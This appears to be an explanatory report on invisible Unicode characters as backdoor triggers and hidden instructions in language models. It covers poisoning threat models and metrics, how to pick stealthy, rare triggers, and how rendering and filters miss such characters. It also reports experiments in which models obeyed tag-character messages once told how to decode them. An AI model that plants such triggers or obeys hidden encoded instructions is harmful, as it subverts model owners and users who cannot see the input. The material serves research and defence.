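# Invisible Unicode characters as backdoor triggers in language models

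## What a backdoor trigger is, and how a character can be present but unseen

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The behaviour it switches on is called the payload. On every other input, the model works as its owner expects. Researchers have built triggers out of odd letter strings, ordinary words, whole sentences, styles of writing, and characters that a screen does not show. Unicode, the standard by which computers store text, contains many of these invisible characters, most of which have ordinary uses in typesetting. A sentence containing one looks the same as a sentence without it, but a program working from the stored text can tell the two apart.

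Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a small example with a visible trigger. Khilar fine-tuned small open models (trained them further on a narrow task) to name capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user. When a user asks the finished model for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, it answers Lima, but it agrees with Quito if the phrase comes before the question. The model's ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it.

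Planting altered examples in training data in this way is called poisoning. The idea came to language models from image recognition. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) trace it to a 2017 demonstration in which an attacker digitally added stickers to stop signs in the training images, so that the trained network misread signs with the sticker.

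### Measuring a backdoor

Two scores describe a backdoored model. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives both as simple proportions:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs on which the payload appears}}{\text{all triggered inputs}} \times 100\%$$

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{clean inputs answered correctly}}{\text{all clean inputs}} \times 100\%$$

A clean input is one without the trigger. In Khilar's models, a working backdoor has an attack success rate near 100% and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 88%. Both measures are needed because a model that gave the attacker's answer to every question would also have a perfect attack success rate, and only its low clean accuracy would distinguish this broken model from a backdoored one.

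Percentages from different papers are not always comparable, because the attacker decides what counts as success. Fendley and colleagues distinguish targeted attacks, which succeed when the model gives one particular wrong label, from untargeted attacks, which succeed when it gives any wrong label. When the model writes free text, some researchers replace the yes-or-no test with a score between 0 and 1, for instance for how insulting the output is. Clean accuracy is also measured in different ways. *BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020), an early study of backdoors in text models, counts the clean inputs on which the backdoored model gives the same label as a model trained only on clean data, so repeating that model's mistakes does not lower the score.

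The third number belongs to the training data:

$$\text{poisoning rate} = \frac{\text{poisoned training examples}}{\text{all training examples}}$$

Raising it generally makes the backdoor more reliable, up to a point. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) varied the rate from 0.5% to 10%, with a style of writing as the trigger. On a hate-speech dataset the attack success rate climbed from 0 to 60% over that range. On film reviews it was already close to 100% when the attacker had poisoned 1% or 2% of the examples. Clean accuracy stayed around 90% throughout, so an owner who checked nothing else would have had no warning even at the top rate. (Fendley and colleagues describe clean performance as falling while the rate rises. On these three datasets it did not fall noticeably.)

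Attackers have other reasons to keep the rate low. More poisoned examples give someone reading the data more chances to notice one. According to *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), a high rate can also shift the model's overall probabilities towards the attacker's chosen answer, which a defender can detect without knowing the trigger.

### Who plants it

Published attacks mostly assume one of two threat models, a threat model being a statement of what the attacker knows and can reach.

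In one kind of attack, the attacker contributes poisoned training data and somebody else trains the model. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who chooses the trigger and the poisoning rate but does not know the model's architecture and takes no part in training. Such an attacker has to avoid alarming the model builder, and *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason most research has studied poisoning rates of 5% or lower. For very large datasets, the poisoned share may be far smaller. According to slides presented in 2025 by Vassilev, of the US standards institute NIST, poisoning can induce failures at about 0.001% of the data, or one example in 100,000. That figure is for poisoning in general, not for invisible triggers.

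Experiments under this threat model can slightly overstate how well an attack would work. Fendley and colleagues point out that many of them assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, and test the poison on exactly that procedure.

In the other threat model, the attacker trains the model with a backdoor and then distributes it, typically by publishing it on a platform where others download it. This attacker can poison any share of the data, even all of it, and can also change the training procedure, for example by rewriting the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce). Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning. They report over 250 million downloads for the top four models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, so the opportunity is large.

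*Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), a paper on defence, assumes that a person who downloads such a model knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's target answer, and has no trusted clean model for comparison. Someone who receives only the finished model also cannot search the training data for suspicious invisible characters, as a builder who holds that data can.

### What a trigger has to do

For the model to learn a trigger, the trigger must be a consistent pattern that is still present in whatever the model reads. It should also be rare in clean text, because a common word would keep activating the payload on innocent inputs and reduce clean accuracy. Finally, people who look at the training data or the triggered input must not notice it. Chen and colleagues call these requirements effectiveness, utility and stealthiness, and add that the trigger should ideally work on many kinds of model.

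It is hard to make a visible trigger both rare and inconspicuous. Early attacks used strings such as "cf", which hardly ever occur in normal prose and therefore look strange to readers. A common word is less noticeable but also appears in clean data. Making a small edit to a word can 
change the meaning of the sentence. Chen and colleagues give the example of changing "not" to "knot", which can undo a negation and confuse the model about its ordinary task.

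An invisible character avoids much of this. It can be very rare in a model's training text, it leaves the wording alone, and a human reader can't see it. However, a short program that lists the characters in a file will find it. The character also doesn't hide other signs of tampering, such as a wrong label. Many attacks are dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker also mislabels the poisoned example. A careful reviewer may remove a scathing film review marked "positive" without ever learning that it contained a trigger. A clean-label attack avoids this problem by altering only examples whose labels a human would accept.

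### The layers of a text

A character can be in a text without appearing on the screen. This is clear once we distinguish four things that people conflate in everyday speech.

A **code point** is the number that Unicode gives to a character. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, a chapter of the standard, sets the range at 0 to 10FFFF in hexadecimal (base 16), which makes 1,114,112 possible numbers. The convention is to write them with the prefix U+, so the letter "a" is U+0061.

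Computers store and transmit text as **bytes**. An encoding turns each code point into one or more bytes. UTF-8, the encoding used in the example below, uses one byte for an unaccented English letter and up to four for other characters.

A **glyph** is the shape that a font draws. Unicode encodes characters and leaves glyphs to fonts and display software. Characters and glyphs do not match one to one. For example, many fonts draw "f" followed by "i" as a single joined shape (Whistler and Freytag, 2022, *Unicode Character Encoding Model*). Some characters produce no glyph. The standard has a class of format characters, which it describes as invisible but affecting neighbouring characters.

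A **token** is the unit of text a language model reads. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with its number. In Khilar's experiments the vocabulary had 49,152 entries, and the tokenizer cut "Quartz ledger:" into four pieces: "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon.

Software can always recover the exact code points from the bytes of a Unicode encoding. But many sequences of code points can produce the same picture on screen, so nobody can tell from the picture which sequence produced it. A person reading the screen sees only the picture, while the tokenizer works from the stored text, so the person and the model can receive different information from the same file.

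Take the word "ideas". In *BadNL*, Chen and colleagues print the test sentence "Manages to be original, even though it rips off many of its ideas" with invisible characters such as U+200B in the last word, which was enough to move their backdoored classifier's verdict from neutral to strongly positive. U+200B is the zero width space. It marks a place where a line may break, in languages such as Thai and Khmer that do not put visible spaces between words. Suppose that one of these characters stands after the "e":

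| Layer | "ideas" | "ideas" with U+200B after the "e" |
|---|---|---|
| Code points | U+0069 U+0064 U+0065 U+0061 U+0073 (five) | U+0069 U+0064 U+0065 U+200B U+0061 U+0073 (six) |
| UTF-8 bytes | 69 64 65 61 73 (five) | 69 64 65 E2 80 8B 61 73 (eight) |
| Picture on screen | ideas | ideas |

UTF-8 produces the three extra bytes by a fixed rule. For a code point of this size, it splits the number's sixteen binary digits into groups of four, six and six, then puts 1110 in front of the first group and 10 in front of each of the others. The hexadecimal number 200B is 0010 000000 001011 in binary, so the three bytes are 11100010, 10000000 and 10001011, or E2, 80 and 8B in hexadecimal.

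The two words look identical on paper, but comparing their code points or bytes shows a difference. At the fourth layer, the result depends on the tokenizer, which may keep the character, split the word around it, or discard it so that the trigger never reaches the model.

Adding an invisible character can still change how text looks. The Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* warns against taking "zero width" too literally, since software that stretches a line to fill a column may add space between the letters on either side of U+200B. Other characters vary more in how they display. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet-style file. It found 130 that had no visible effect in any of them, but does not claim that these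 are invisible everywhere.

### A trigger is not a hidden message

An attacker can also use invisible characters to hide an instruction instead of a trigger, and people often confuse reports of the two attacks. The attacker writes a message in ordinary words and encodes it in invisible characters, and a model that nobody has tampered with may decode and obey it.

Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, measured how often this works by giving models trivia questions that contained an invisible message telling them to reply with some other word. Graves wrote the messages in two ways. One used a pair of zero-width characters as the 0 and 1 of a binary code, so the twelve characters of "Reply VIOLET" became 96 invisible ones. The other used Unicode's tag characters, an invisible set that matches English letters, digits and punctuation one for one. Graves collected 8,308 answers from five OpenAI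 and Anthropic models that have since been superseded. With no hint that a message was there and no way to run code, the models obeyed at most 1.1% of the time. When they could run code, they obeyed between 0 and 11% of the time. When the prompt also explained how to decode the characters, the rate reached 98 to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding. The high figures therefore show that models can read such messages when told how, but are much weaker evidence of what happens when a hidden message simply turns up in a web page.

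Invisible characters also have legitimate uses. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) puts tag characters into assignment briefs to help instructors detect answers copied straight from a chatbot. The tag characters change the brief's stored bytes but none of its visible glyphs.

A trigger works because training has linked it to a response, not because it contains a message. U+200B doesn't mean "call this review positive", and a different attacker could link the same character to a different response. In Graves's experiments, the decoding rule came either from the prompt or from what the model had already learned. In a backdoored model, the link between trigger and response is stored in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a single character is enough to produce the response.

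An investigator can use this difference when a document containing invisible characters makes a model misbehave. If the characters spell out an instruction, decoding them reveals what the attacker wanted, and other models may obey it too. If they are a trigger, there is nothing to decode, and an untampered model given the same document will not produce the payload in response, though a stray character in the middle of a word may still affect how it processes the text. Deleting the characters stops the misbehaviour in both cases, but the backdoored model keeps the learned response in its weights and can misbehave again when another input contains the trigger.

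## Which Unicode characters are invisible, and what they are for

An attacker can choose from about 400 invisible characters for a trigger. Nearly all of them have ordinary uses, such as marking where a line may break, whether two letters should join, or which direction a sentence runs. These uses matter to the attacker because a character that many people type every day makes a poor secret signal.

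### Line breaks

The zero width space (U+200B) marks possible line breaks in Thai, Khmer, Burmese and Japanese. English web pages also sometimes contain it, inside long strings that would otherwise run off the edge of the screen.

The word joiner (U+2060) prevents a line break between the characters on either side of it. In the Unicode Consortium's example, "base+delta", a word joiner after the first "e" keeps the plus sign on the same line as "base".

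An older character, U+FEFF, once had this job too. Today it mostly serves as the byte order mark, which a program puts at the start of a file to show the order in which the file stores its bytes. UTF-8 has only one possible byte order, but some programs write the mark anyway to show that the file is in UTF-8. Appending such a file to another leaves a stray mark in the middle of the text.

The soft hyphen (U+00AD) marks where a word may break across lines. In the middle of a line, "therapist" with a soft hyphen after "ther" looks like plain "therapist". If the line breaks there, the software usually draws a hyphen, so a trigger made of this character would be visible in some windows and not in others.

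### Joining letters and building emoji

In the Arabic script, neighbouring letters connect as in cursive handwriting. The zero width non-joiner (U+200C) stops two letters from connecting, and the zero width joiner (U+200D) connects letters that would otherwise stay apart. Persian uses the Arabic script and needs the non-joiner for standard spelling. Many Persian present-tense verbs begin with the prefix *mi-*, and the non-joiner separates it from the rest of the verb without leaving a full space. Iran's national character standard calls the non-joiner the "pseudo space".

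Both characters also control how consonants combine in the scripts of India. A sign called the virama removes the vowel that a consonant otherwise carries, and the consonant then often fuses with the next one. A joiner after the virama produces a shortened "half-form" of the first consonant instead. A non-joiner in the same place prevents the fusion and usually leaves the virama visible. The Unicode Consortium warns programmers that this choice can be part of a word's spelling, although a spell-checker or search program should normally ignore both characters.

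The joiner also combines several emoji into one. A woman, a joiner and a laptop make a woman at a computer, and the emoji for a family of four can contain three joiners.

### Variation selectors

A variation selector changes the form of the character before it. Unicode has 16 of them at U+FE00 to U+FE0F and another 240 at U+E0100 to U+E01EF. The Mongolian script has four of its own (U+180B to U+180D, and U+180F), because a Mongolian letter can take several shapes and the writer sometimes needs a particular one.

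A selector has a visible effect only in combinations that the Unicode Consortium has listed. One list covers emoji. For example, U+FE0F after a plain heart symbol selects the coloured emoji heart. Another list covers Chinese characters, which Japanese also uses. The second character of the Japanese surname Watanabe has many written forms, and a register of names can use selectors to record which form a family uses.

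*Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks* (Sato, Takezawa and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the mechanism with the character for "mackerel", U+9BD6. The character has two forms, and four different selectors can follow it. Two of them produce the character's default form, so adding either one changes the stored text but not its appearance. A selector also has no visible effect after a character with no listed combination, such as the letter "e".

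### Direction, mathematics and sorting

Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, and software needs rules for ordering a sentence that mixes them with English. Twelve characters adjust those rules. Three are single marks, such as the left-to-right mark (U+200E), which acts like an invisible left-to-right letter. The other nine mark the start or end of a stretch of text. Some of them visibly rearrange that text. For example, the right-to-left override (U+202E) makes English letters appear in reverse order, so it is a poor choice for an attacker who wants the text to look unchanged.

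The invisible mathematical operators (U+2061 to U+2064) encode what readers of a formula have to infer. In *f(x)*, U+2061 shows that *f* is a function applied to *x*, while U+2062 would show that *f* is multiplied by *x*. U+2063 stands for an unwritten comma and U+2064 for an unwritten plus sign.

The combining grapheme joiner (U+034F) mainly affects sorting and, despite its name, doesn't join anything. Slovak dictionaries treat "ch" as one letter, but putting this character between the "c" and the "h" makes software sort them as two. It also stops software from reordering accents or vowel marks when the writer wants to keep their order, as with certain marks in Hebrew.

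### Tags and control codes

The Tags block (U+E0000 to U+E007F) contains 97 tag characters, originally meant to label the language of a passage. The Unicode Consortium abandoned that use in version 5.1 of the standard and repurposed the characters for emoji in version 9.0. The emoji for the flag of Scotland consists of a black flag, tag characters that spell a region code, and a final tag that ends the sequence. The flags of England and Wales are encoded the same way.

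Unicode also inherited 65 control codes from older standards, at U+0000 to U+001F and U+007F to U+009F. The most familiar are tab and line feed. Others date from teleprinters and early terminals, such as BEL (U+0007), which rang a bell, and ENQ (U+0005), which prompted the machine at the other end to send its identification. Unicode specifies how to treat a handful of them and leaves the rest to the programs that use them.

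### The Default_Ignorable_Code_Point property

Software that cannot draw a letter should show a placeholder, such as a box, so that the reader knows something is there. A placeholder would be wrong for a joiner, which has no shape of its own even when the software fully supports it. Unicode therefore has a yes-or-no property, Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, which marks the code points that software should leave invisible when it has no special support for them. The property is normative, meaning that it belongs to the binding part of the standard.

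The documentation in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Character Database* (2024) derives the property from other properties. In the notation of sets:

$$D = (O \cup F \cup V) \setminus (W \cup A \cup E \cup P)$$

*D* is the set of default-ignorable code points. Three sets go in:

- *O* is a list of individual extras, named Other_Default_Ignorable_Code_Point.
- *F* is the set of all format characters.
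- *V* is the set of all variation selectors.

Four sets come out again:

- *W* is white space.
- *A* is the three interlinear annotation characters (U+FFF9 to U+FFFB), which separate a text from a gloss on it.
- *E* is a range of controls for arranging Egyptian hieroglyphs (U+13430 to U+1343F).
- *P* is a small group of visible signs that go with the characters after them, such as the Arabic year sign (U+0601), which belongs with the digits of a year.

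The Arabic year sign is excluded because it has a visible shape, and hiding it would lose part of the text. Annotation characters have no shape, but they are excluded because dropping only these characters would run the gloss into the sentence, and a reader could misunderstand both.

*O* includes the extra characters because no general rule covers them. For example, Unicode classes the combining grapheme joiner as neither a format character nor a variation selector. The extras also include the Hangul fillers, which stand in for a missing part of a Korean syllable.

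*O* also contains code points to which Unicode has not yet assigned a character, and these make up most of the property. A test file in Android's source code lists every default-ignorable range in an older version of Unicode. The ranges add up to 4,173 code points, 4,096 of which lie between U+E0000 and U+E0FFF. Only 337 of those are characters so far: the 97 tags and the 240 supplementary variation selectors. The Unicode Consortium has reserved the rest for future characters of the same kind and recommends that software already draw nothing for them. A filter that checks only for named characters would miss them.

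The Unicode Consortium deliberately does not give control codes the property. If a program neither interprets a control code nor has a normal way to display it, the Consortium recommends showing a visible placeholder to avoid security problems.

### Four descriptions that do not coincide

Papers on invisible characters use "invisible", "zero-width", "format character" and "default-ignorable" almost interchangeably, but each term describes a different set of characters. For instance, an ordinary accent has no width of its own but is visible, while the space between two words is invisible but has width. The table gives an example character for each of the main mismatches between these terms.

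| Character | Draws nothing itself | Zero width | Format character | Default-ignorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U+200B zero width space | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| U+FE0F variation selector | yes | yes | no | yes |
| U+115F Hangul filler | yes | no | no | yes |
| U+0020 ordinary space | yes | no | no | no |
| U+0301 acute accent (combining) | no | yes | no | no |
| U+0601 Arabic year sign | no | no | yes | no |
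| U+0005 ENQ | depends on the software | depends on the software | no | no |

Even the width column is partly a matter of convention. A patch posted on Sourceware, which hosts the GNU C library used by most Linux systems, gives U+115F a width of two terminal cells and the soft hyphen a width of one, although both characters are default-ignorable.

Of the first three terms, only "format character" has an exact meaning in the standard. Unicode gives every code point one general category, written as a two-letter code. Format characters are those in category Cf, which includes the zero width space, both joiners, the word joiner, the direction marks and the tags. Control codes are in Cc. Variation selectors and the combining grapheme joiner are in Mn, the category of nonspacing marks, along with the accents of European languages and many vowel signs of Asian ones. The Hangul fillers are classified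 as letters, in category Lo.

A program that searches a text for Cf therefore finds a zero width space but misses all 260 variation selectors, including the Mongolian ones. Adding Mn to the search catches them, but it also catches every combining accent, so deleting every match would damage ordinary writing.

### The alphabets researchers have used

Researchers have selected invisible characters in different ways. Chen and colleagues chose their triggers from 24 zero-width characters and 31 ASCII control codes. They excluded NUL (U+0000) because some Python functions cannot read it. The range U+0000 to U+001F contains 31 codes besides NUL. If those are the 31 they used, their list includes tab and line feed, which are common and affect the layout of text.

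Pajola and Conti (2021), in *Fall of Giants*, also arrived at 24 zero-width characters, for an evasion attack on commercial text-analysis services. Unicode has no property called "zero-width", so anyone compiling a list must decide what belongs on it. These papers also use terms loosely. Chen and colleagues call all their invisible characters control characters, though U+200B is a format character, and Pajola and Conti, in their text, call U+200C the joiner, though it is the non-joiner.

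*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* started from general categories instead. Its method is meant to let owners mark their documents and later detect whether someone trained a model on them. The display test covered 235 characters, made up of the 65 control codes in Cc and the 170 format characters in Cf, 97 of which were tags. Of the 235, 130 passed. The researchers then dropped the nine remaining direction characters, which can alter the display in other settings, and used the other 121 in the main experiments.

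This method is more systematic than a hand-picked list, but it could not have found variation selectors because the search did not include Mn, the category that contains them. The two main blocks of selectors contain 256 characters, about twice as many as the 130 that passed the test. A byte also has 256 possible values, so a person can hide any file as a string of selectors, one for each byte. Sato and colleagues use selectors more simply, to mark Chinese and Japanese text as the output of a language model.

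Having more invisible characters to choose from allows a hidden message to be shorter, but for a trigger it mainly affects how hard the trigger is to guess. A tester who suspects a single invisible character can try all 400 or so in a few minutes, although the backdoor may also depend on where the character appears in the text. Combinations are much harder to search, since the 121 characters in the provenance study can form 121⁴, or about 214 million, ordered groups of four.

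### Accidental activation

A backdoor cannot tell an attacker's zero width joiner from one in a family emoji, except by what stands around it. If the model has learned to respond to the character wherever it occurs, the rate of accidents is easy to estimate:

$$\text{accidental activation rate} = p \times r$$

Here *p* is the share of clean inputs that contain the character, and *r* is the share of those on which the payload appears. If one message in 200 contains a joiner and the backdoor works 98% of the time, the payload would appear on 0.49% of ordinary messages, or 4,900 in every million. This would hardly affect clean accuracy, but it would give users thousands of chances to notice and report something odd.

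The value of *p* depends heavily on who uses the model. A test set of English film reviews may contain no non-joiners, while a carefully edited page of Persian will probably contain several. A backdoor triggered by the non-joiner could therefore pass every check in English but constantly activate by accident for Persian readers. The zero width space poses the same problem in Khmer and Thai, as does U+FE0F wherever people use emoji.

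Sato and colleagues had to consider how often characters occur in human writing when they designed their watermarks, because a common character cannot prove that a machine wrote the text. For English, they replaced ordinary spaces with U+2004, a space of slightly different width, after checking that it never occurred in WMT-14, a standard machine translation dataset. For Chinese and Japanese, they judged that natural text already contains some variation selectors, so they put selectors on every other Chinese character, assuming this pattern doesn't arise naturally. The WMT-14 check covered only one visible-width space in one dataset, so it is weak evidence of how often joiners or selectors occur on the web.

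The same reasoning applies to triggers, which need a rare combination of character and surroundings. U+FE0F is common after a heart but has no purpose after the letter "e". Two joiners in a row are odd anywhere, since the second has no effect. A model might learn to respond only to the rare combination, particularly if its training data also contains many ordinary uses of the character with normal answers. It might instead learn to respond to the character anywhere, which would set off the backdoor on ordinary text. An attacker who poisons someone else's training data cannot be sure which pattern the model will learn.

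Longer triggers reduce the risk further. A similar problem arises in the provenance study, where a short mark is more likely to appear by chance. The study's marks consist of eight groups of four characters.

Tag characters hardly need such precautions, because their only current use in the standard is in emoji flags, and only the flags of England, Scotland and Wales are in general use. A backdoor that responded to any tag character might misfire on messages containing those flags, such as messages about football or rugby, but on little else. One that responded only to a tag character with no black flag emoji before it would almost never be triggered by ordinary writing. The exceptions would mostly be texts in which someone else has hidden tag characters, as instructors sometimes do in assignment briefs. A student who pasted such a brief into a backdoored model could set off the payload by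 accident.

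## How software draws these characters as nothing, and when it shows them

A trigger made of an invisible character stays hidden only where the software displaying the text draws nothing for it. Most software draws nothing, because the Unicode Standard recommends this and the common display libraries follow the recommendation. But some of these characters change how the letters next to them look or where a line breaks, and some programs display a box or a warning.

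### From stored text to the screen

Take the word "ideas" again, with a zero width space (U+200B) after the "e". A browser has six code points to display, and goes through roughly these steps:

1. It splits the text into runs, each with a single font, script and direction. An English sentence with one Arabic word in the middle makes three runs. Most invisible characters belong to no particular script, so they stay in the same run as their neighbours.
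2. It looks up each code point in the font's character map, a table of the characters that the font can draw.
3. It fits the glyphs to one another, for example by connecting Arabic letters, and works out their positions. Programmers call this shaping.
4. It hides the glyphs of characters that should not appear.
5. It draws what is left.

Many programs leave the second, third and fourth steps to a shaping library. HarfBuzz, a free one used by Firefox and others, takes Unicode text and returns positioned glyphs. For each glyph it records an advance, which is how far to move along the line before placing the next glyph, and a cluster number, which is the position in the original text of the character the glyph came from.

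The zero width space disappears at the fourth step. By default, HarfBuzz replaces the glyph of a default-ignorable character with the font's ordinary space and sets its advance to zero, according to Taylor and Esfahbod's documentation in the HarfBuzz source code. The character then has no ink and no width, so "ideas" takes up the same room as before. A program can also tell HarfBuzz to delete these glyphs. HarfBuzz also deletes them when the font has no space glyph and the program has not supplied another blank one, according to the code in *Branch 'master'*, a log of changes to the library.

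HarfBuzz has an automated test in which a character disappears from the output. The input is five code points: a "u", an arc that spans two letters, the combining grapheme joiner (U+034F), an acute accent and an "i". The expected output is four glyphs, with none for the grapheme joiner. Two have advances of 1,266 and 528 units, evidently the letters, and the other two have advances of zero, as accents do. The "i" still has cluster number 4, its position in the original text counting from zero, so when someone clicks on a letter, a program can find its place in the stored text.

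In his mailing-list reply *please remove U+115F U+1160 from default_ignorable*, Esfahbod (2013) explained that HarfBuzz removes variation selectors earlier, at the second step, when it looks up characters in the character map. If the font has a special form for that character and selector, HarfBuzz uses it. An "e" followed by a selector has no special form, so the reader sees a plain "e".

A program can show default-ignorable characters if it uses a font that has visible symbols for them. HarfBuzz has a setting that keeps the font's own glyphs for these characters, and it overrides the setting that deletes them.

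### When the font has no glyph

If a font lacks a character, the program usually tries other fonts. If none has it, the program draws a stand-in, such as an empty box or the code point's hexadecimal number. The Unicode Consortium's *Display of Unsupported Characters* makes exceptions for white space, which should appear as a gap, and default-ignorable characters, which should not appear at all.

The second exception keeps text readable on software that is older than the text. On a phone that doesn't support the Scottish flag emoji, for example, the recipient should see a plain black flag. Without the exception, six boxes would follow the flag, one for each tag character. The rule works well when the writer is honest, but software also hides characters that serve no purpose for the program or the reader.

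Browsers took some time to follow the rule everywhere. Ishida (2011), in *Default ignorable code points*, complained to the group developing HTML that direction marks usually displayed wrongly in dialog boxes, page titles and tooltips, for instance as empty boxes. The same character could be invisible in a web page but visible in the page's title. Ishida wanted the HTML specification to make browsers hide the marks even when the platform they ran on handled them badly.

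A developer explained in a Mozilla bug report that Firefox filtered out any default-ignorable characters left over after shaping, so that an incomplete font wouldn't produce boxes. The developer added that HarfBuzz had since improved and that Firefox could perhaps drop the filter.

Control codes are not default-ignorable, so they lack this protection. In the HarfBuzz discussion *Don't render control characters?*, a developer of the library argued for keeping the glyphs of control codes by default while removing those of default-ignorable characters. An attacker who uses a control code, as Chen and colleagues did in some experiments, therefore runs a greater risk that a box will appear on screen.

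### Changes to the surrounding text

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* dropped 105 of its 235 control and format characters because they failed the display test. Some appeared as visible shapes, like the Arabic number sign (U+0600), and others altered the layout, like the right-to-left override (U+202E). Tab and line feed belong to the same categories and would fail because they alter the layout.

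Whether a character passed the test depended on the surrounding text. The left-to-right override (U+202D) has no visible effect on English, which already runs left to right, but it can rearrange Arabic or Hebrew.

Joiners and non-joiners are easiest to see in Arabic script. The Unicode Consortium describes three ways to draw two adjacent letters, which are as a single combined shape, as two connected shapes, or as two separate shapes. A joiner selects the closest connection that the font offers, and a non-joiner selects the loosest. A non-joiner in the middle of an Arabic word tends to leave a visible break. A joiner between letters that already connect changes less, although for historical reasons it prevents Arabic letters from forming a combined shape.

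Joiners and non-joiners are harder to notice in English text. In a font that draws "fi" as one shape, a non-joiner between the letters separates them, but few readers would notice. A joiner between two x's normally has no visible effect.

The zero width space should not disturb Arabic joining, but it allows a line to break. If the altered "ideas" falls at the edge of a window, "ide" may end one line and "as" begin the next, without a hyphen. A reviewer might see this break in a narrow window even if the attacker checked the text in a wide one and did not. The word joiner (U+2060) prevents a break, so it can push a longer piece of text onto the next line, which looks much more like ordinary line wrapping.

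Variation selectors are easy to notice after symbols that have an emoji form, because U+FE0F can turn a plain symbol into a coloured emoji and U+FE0E can do the reverse.

Selectors have also exposed faults in display software. When the source of a web page has a line break between two Chinese characters, a browser should normally ignore the break, because Chinese does not put spaces between words. Mozilla developers found that Firefox checked only one code point on each side of the break. If a selector followed the first Chinese character, Firefox checked the selector instead of the character and could fail to ignore the break. Mozilla's testers reproduced the fault on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, and the developers have since closed the bug.

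Inserting an invisible character can also break up a sequence that software treats as a unit. If a zero width space comes between a letter and its combining accent, the accent no longer attaches to the letter, and some software draws it over a dotted circle. Similarly, software that supports the fraction slash (U+2044) formats the digits on either side of it as a fraction, and an invisible character among the digits can disrupt this formatting.

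### Cursors, counts and searches

Someone editing the text may notice an invisible character that a reader would miss. Many programs move the cursor by grapheme clusters, which are roughly what people think of as single characters, such as an "e" with a combining accent. Unicode's rules attach joiners, non-joiners and variation selectors to the preceding character, so one key press moves the cursor past that character and the invisible one together. A zero width space forms its own cluster, so the cursor seems to stay still for one key press as it passes.

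The table applies Unicode's rules to "ideas" with different characters inserted after the "e". Programs that move the cursor or count in some other way will give different results.

| Character added | Code points | Grapheme clusters | Can a line break there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 5 | no |
| U+200B zero width space | 6 | 6 | yes, with no hyphen |
| U+00AD soft hyphen | 6 | 6 | yes, usually with a hyphen |
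| U+2060 word joiner | 6 | 6 | no |
| U+200D zero width joiner | 6 | 5 | no |
| U+FE0F variation selector | 6 | 5 | no |

A program that counts code points finds six in "ideas" in every row except the first. The extra code point is a clear sign of tampering in a single word, but hardly anyone would notice it in the count for a whole page.

Searching can also expose the character. If someone searches for "ideas" in a program that compares exact code points, the program will not find the altered word, even though it is on the screen. The Unicode Consortium considers this a poor way to search because users don't expect invisible differences to matter. It recommends ignoring most format characters, but says that no exact list would suit every kind of search. A program that follows this advice will find the word, so the search won't reveal the hidden character.

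### Differences between programs

Two programs on one computer may display the same file differently because they use different fonts, settings or shaping libraries. HarfBuzz is one such library, and its manual lists Uniscribe on Windows and CoreText on macOS as alternatives. An attacker can check how a trigger displays in a few programs, but cannot choose which program a reviewer will use.

Terminals arrange text in a grid of equal cells, so a program running in one has to predict how many cells each character will occupy. If the program and the terminal assign different widths to a soft hyphen, which the GNU C library patch mentioned earlier counts as one cell wide, the cursor ends up in the wrong column. The text editor Vim avoids the problem for the zero width space by printing it as "<200b>". But it combines variation selectors with the preceding character, as it does accents, so they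 remain hidden.

There is less evidence about phones. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, a study of evasion attacks on spam filters, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent altered spam from one Samsung phone to another and to an iPhone 15 Pro Max. They used only alterations that survived delivery. Their results show that such alterations can reach a phone, but not that every messaging app draws nothing for every invisible character.

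Word processors hide most of these characters during normal editing but can show some on request. In Microsoft Word, the button that shows paragraph marks also shows optional hyphens, Word's version of the soft hyphen. The Unicode Consortium permits a "Show Hidden" mode and suggests using it to point out characters that have no effect, such as the second of two joiners in a row.

Code editors have gone further in showing hidden characters, because one in source code can change what a program does. In late 2021 researchers publicized how direction characters could make source code look different from the code the computer would run. Microsoft's editor VS Code soon began to highlight unusual invisible characters by default. GitHub, where programmers store and review code, added a warning to files containing direction characters, and in 2025 extended it to other hidden Unicode text.

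These warnings would help a reviewer who opens a poisoned file in one of those programs. They are less useful for a large training set, which people rarely read in full in an editor. They also cannot show whether a character is malicious, since a file of Persian text or emoji will contain many legitimate invisible characters.

### A proposal to show misplaced characters

Freytag, Davis and Scherer, who work on the Unicode Standard, have proposed making this distinction by context. Their proposal, *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (2026), defines a class of "misplaced" default-ignorable characters and recommends that software draw each one as a missing glyph, typically a box. They were responding to plans by outside groups to attach hidden metadata to text with variation selectors, and they also had in mind attacks, including hidden instructions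 to AI systems.

A character counts as misplaced if it has no reasonable interpretation where it stands. The proposal's criteria include:

- a variation selector with no suitable character immediately before it, such as one at the start of a text or after another selector
- a tag character outside a valid emoji sequence
- a default-ignorable character that repeats the one before it, except within a sequence of tags
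- a Hangul filler with no Korean letter beside it
- a combining grapheme joiner that is not between letters or combining marks
- any deprecated or unassigned default-ignorable code point.

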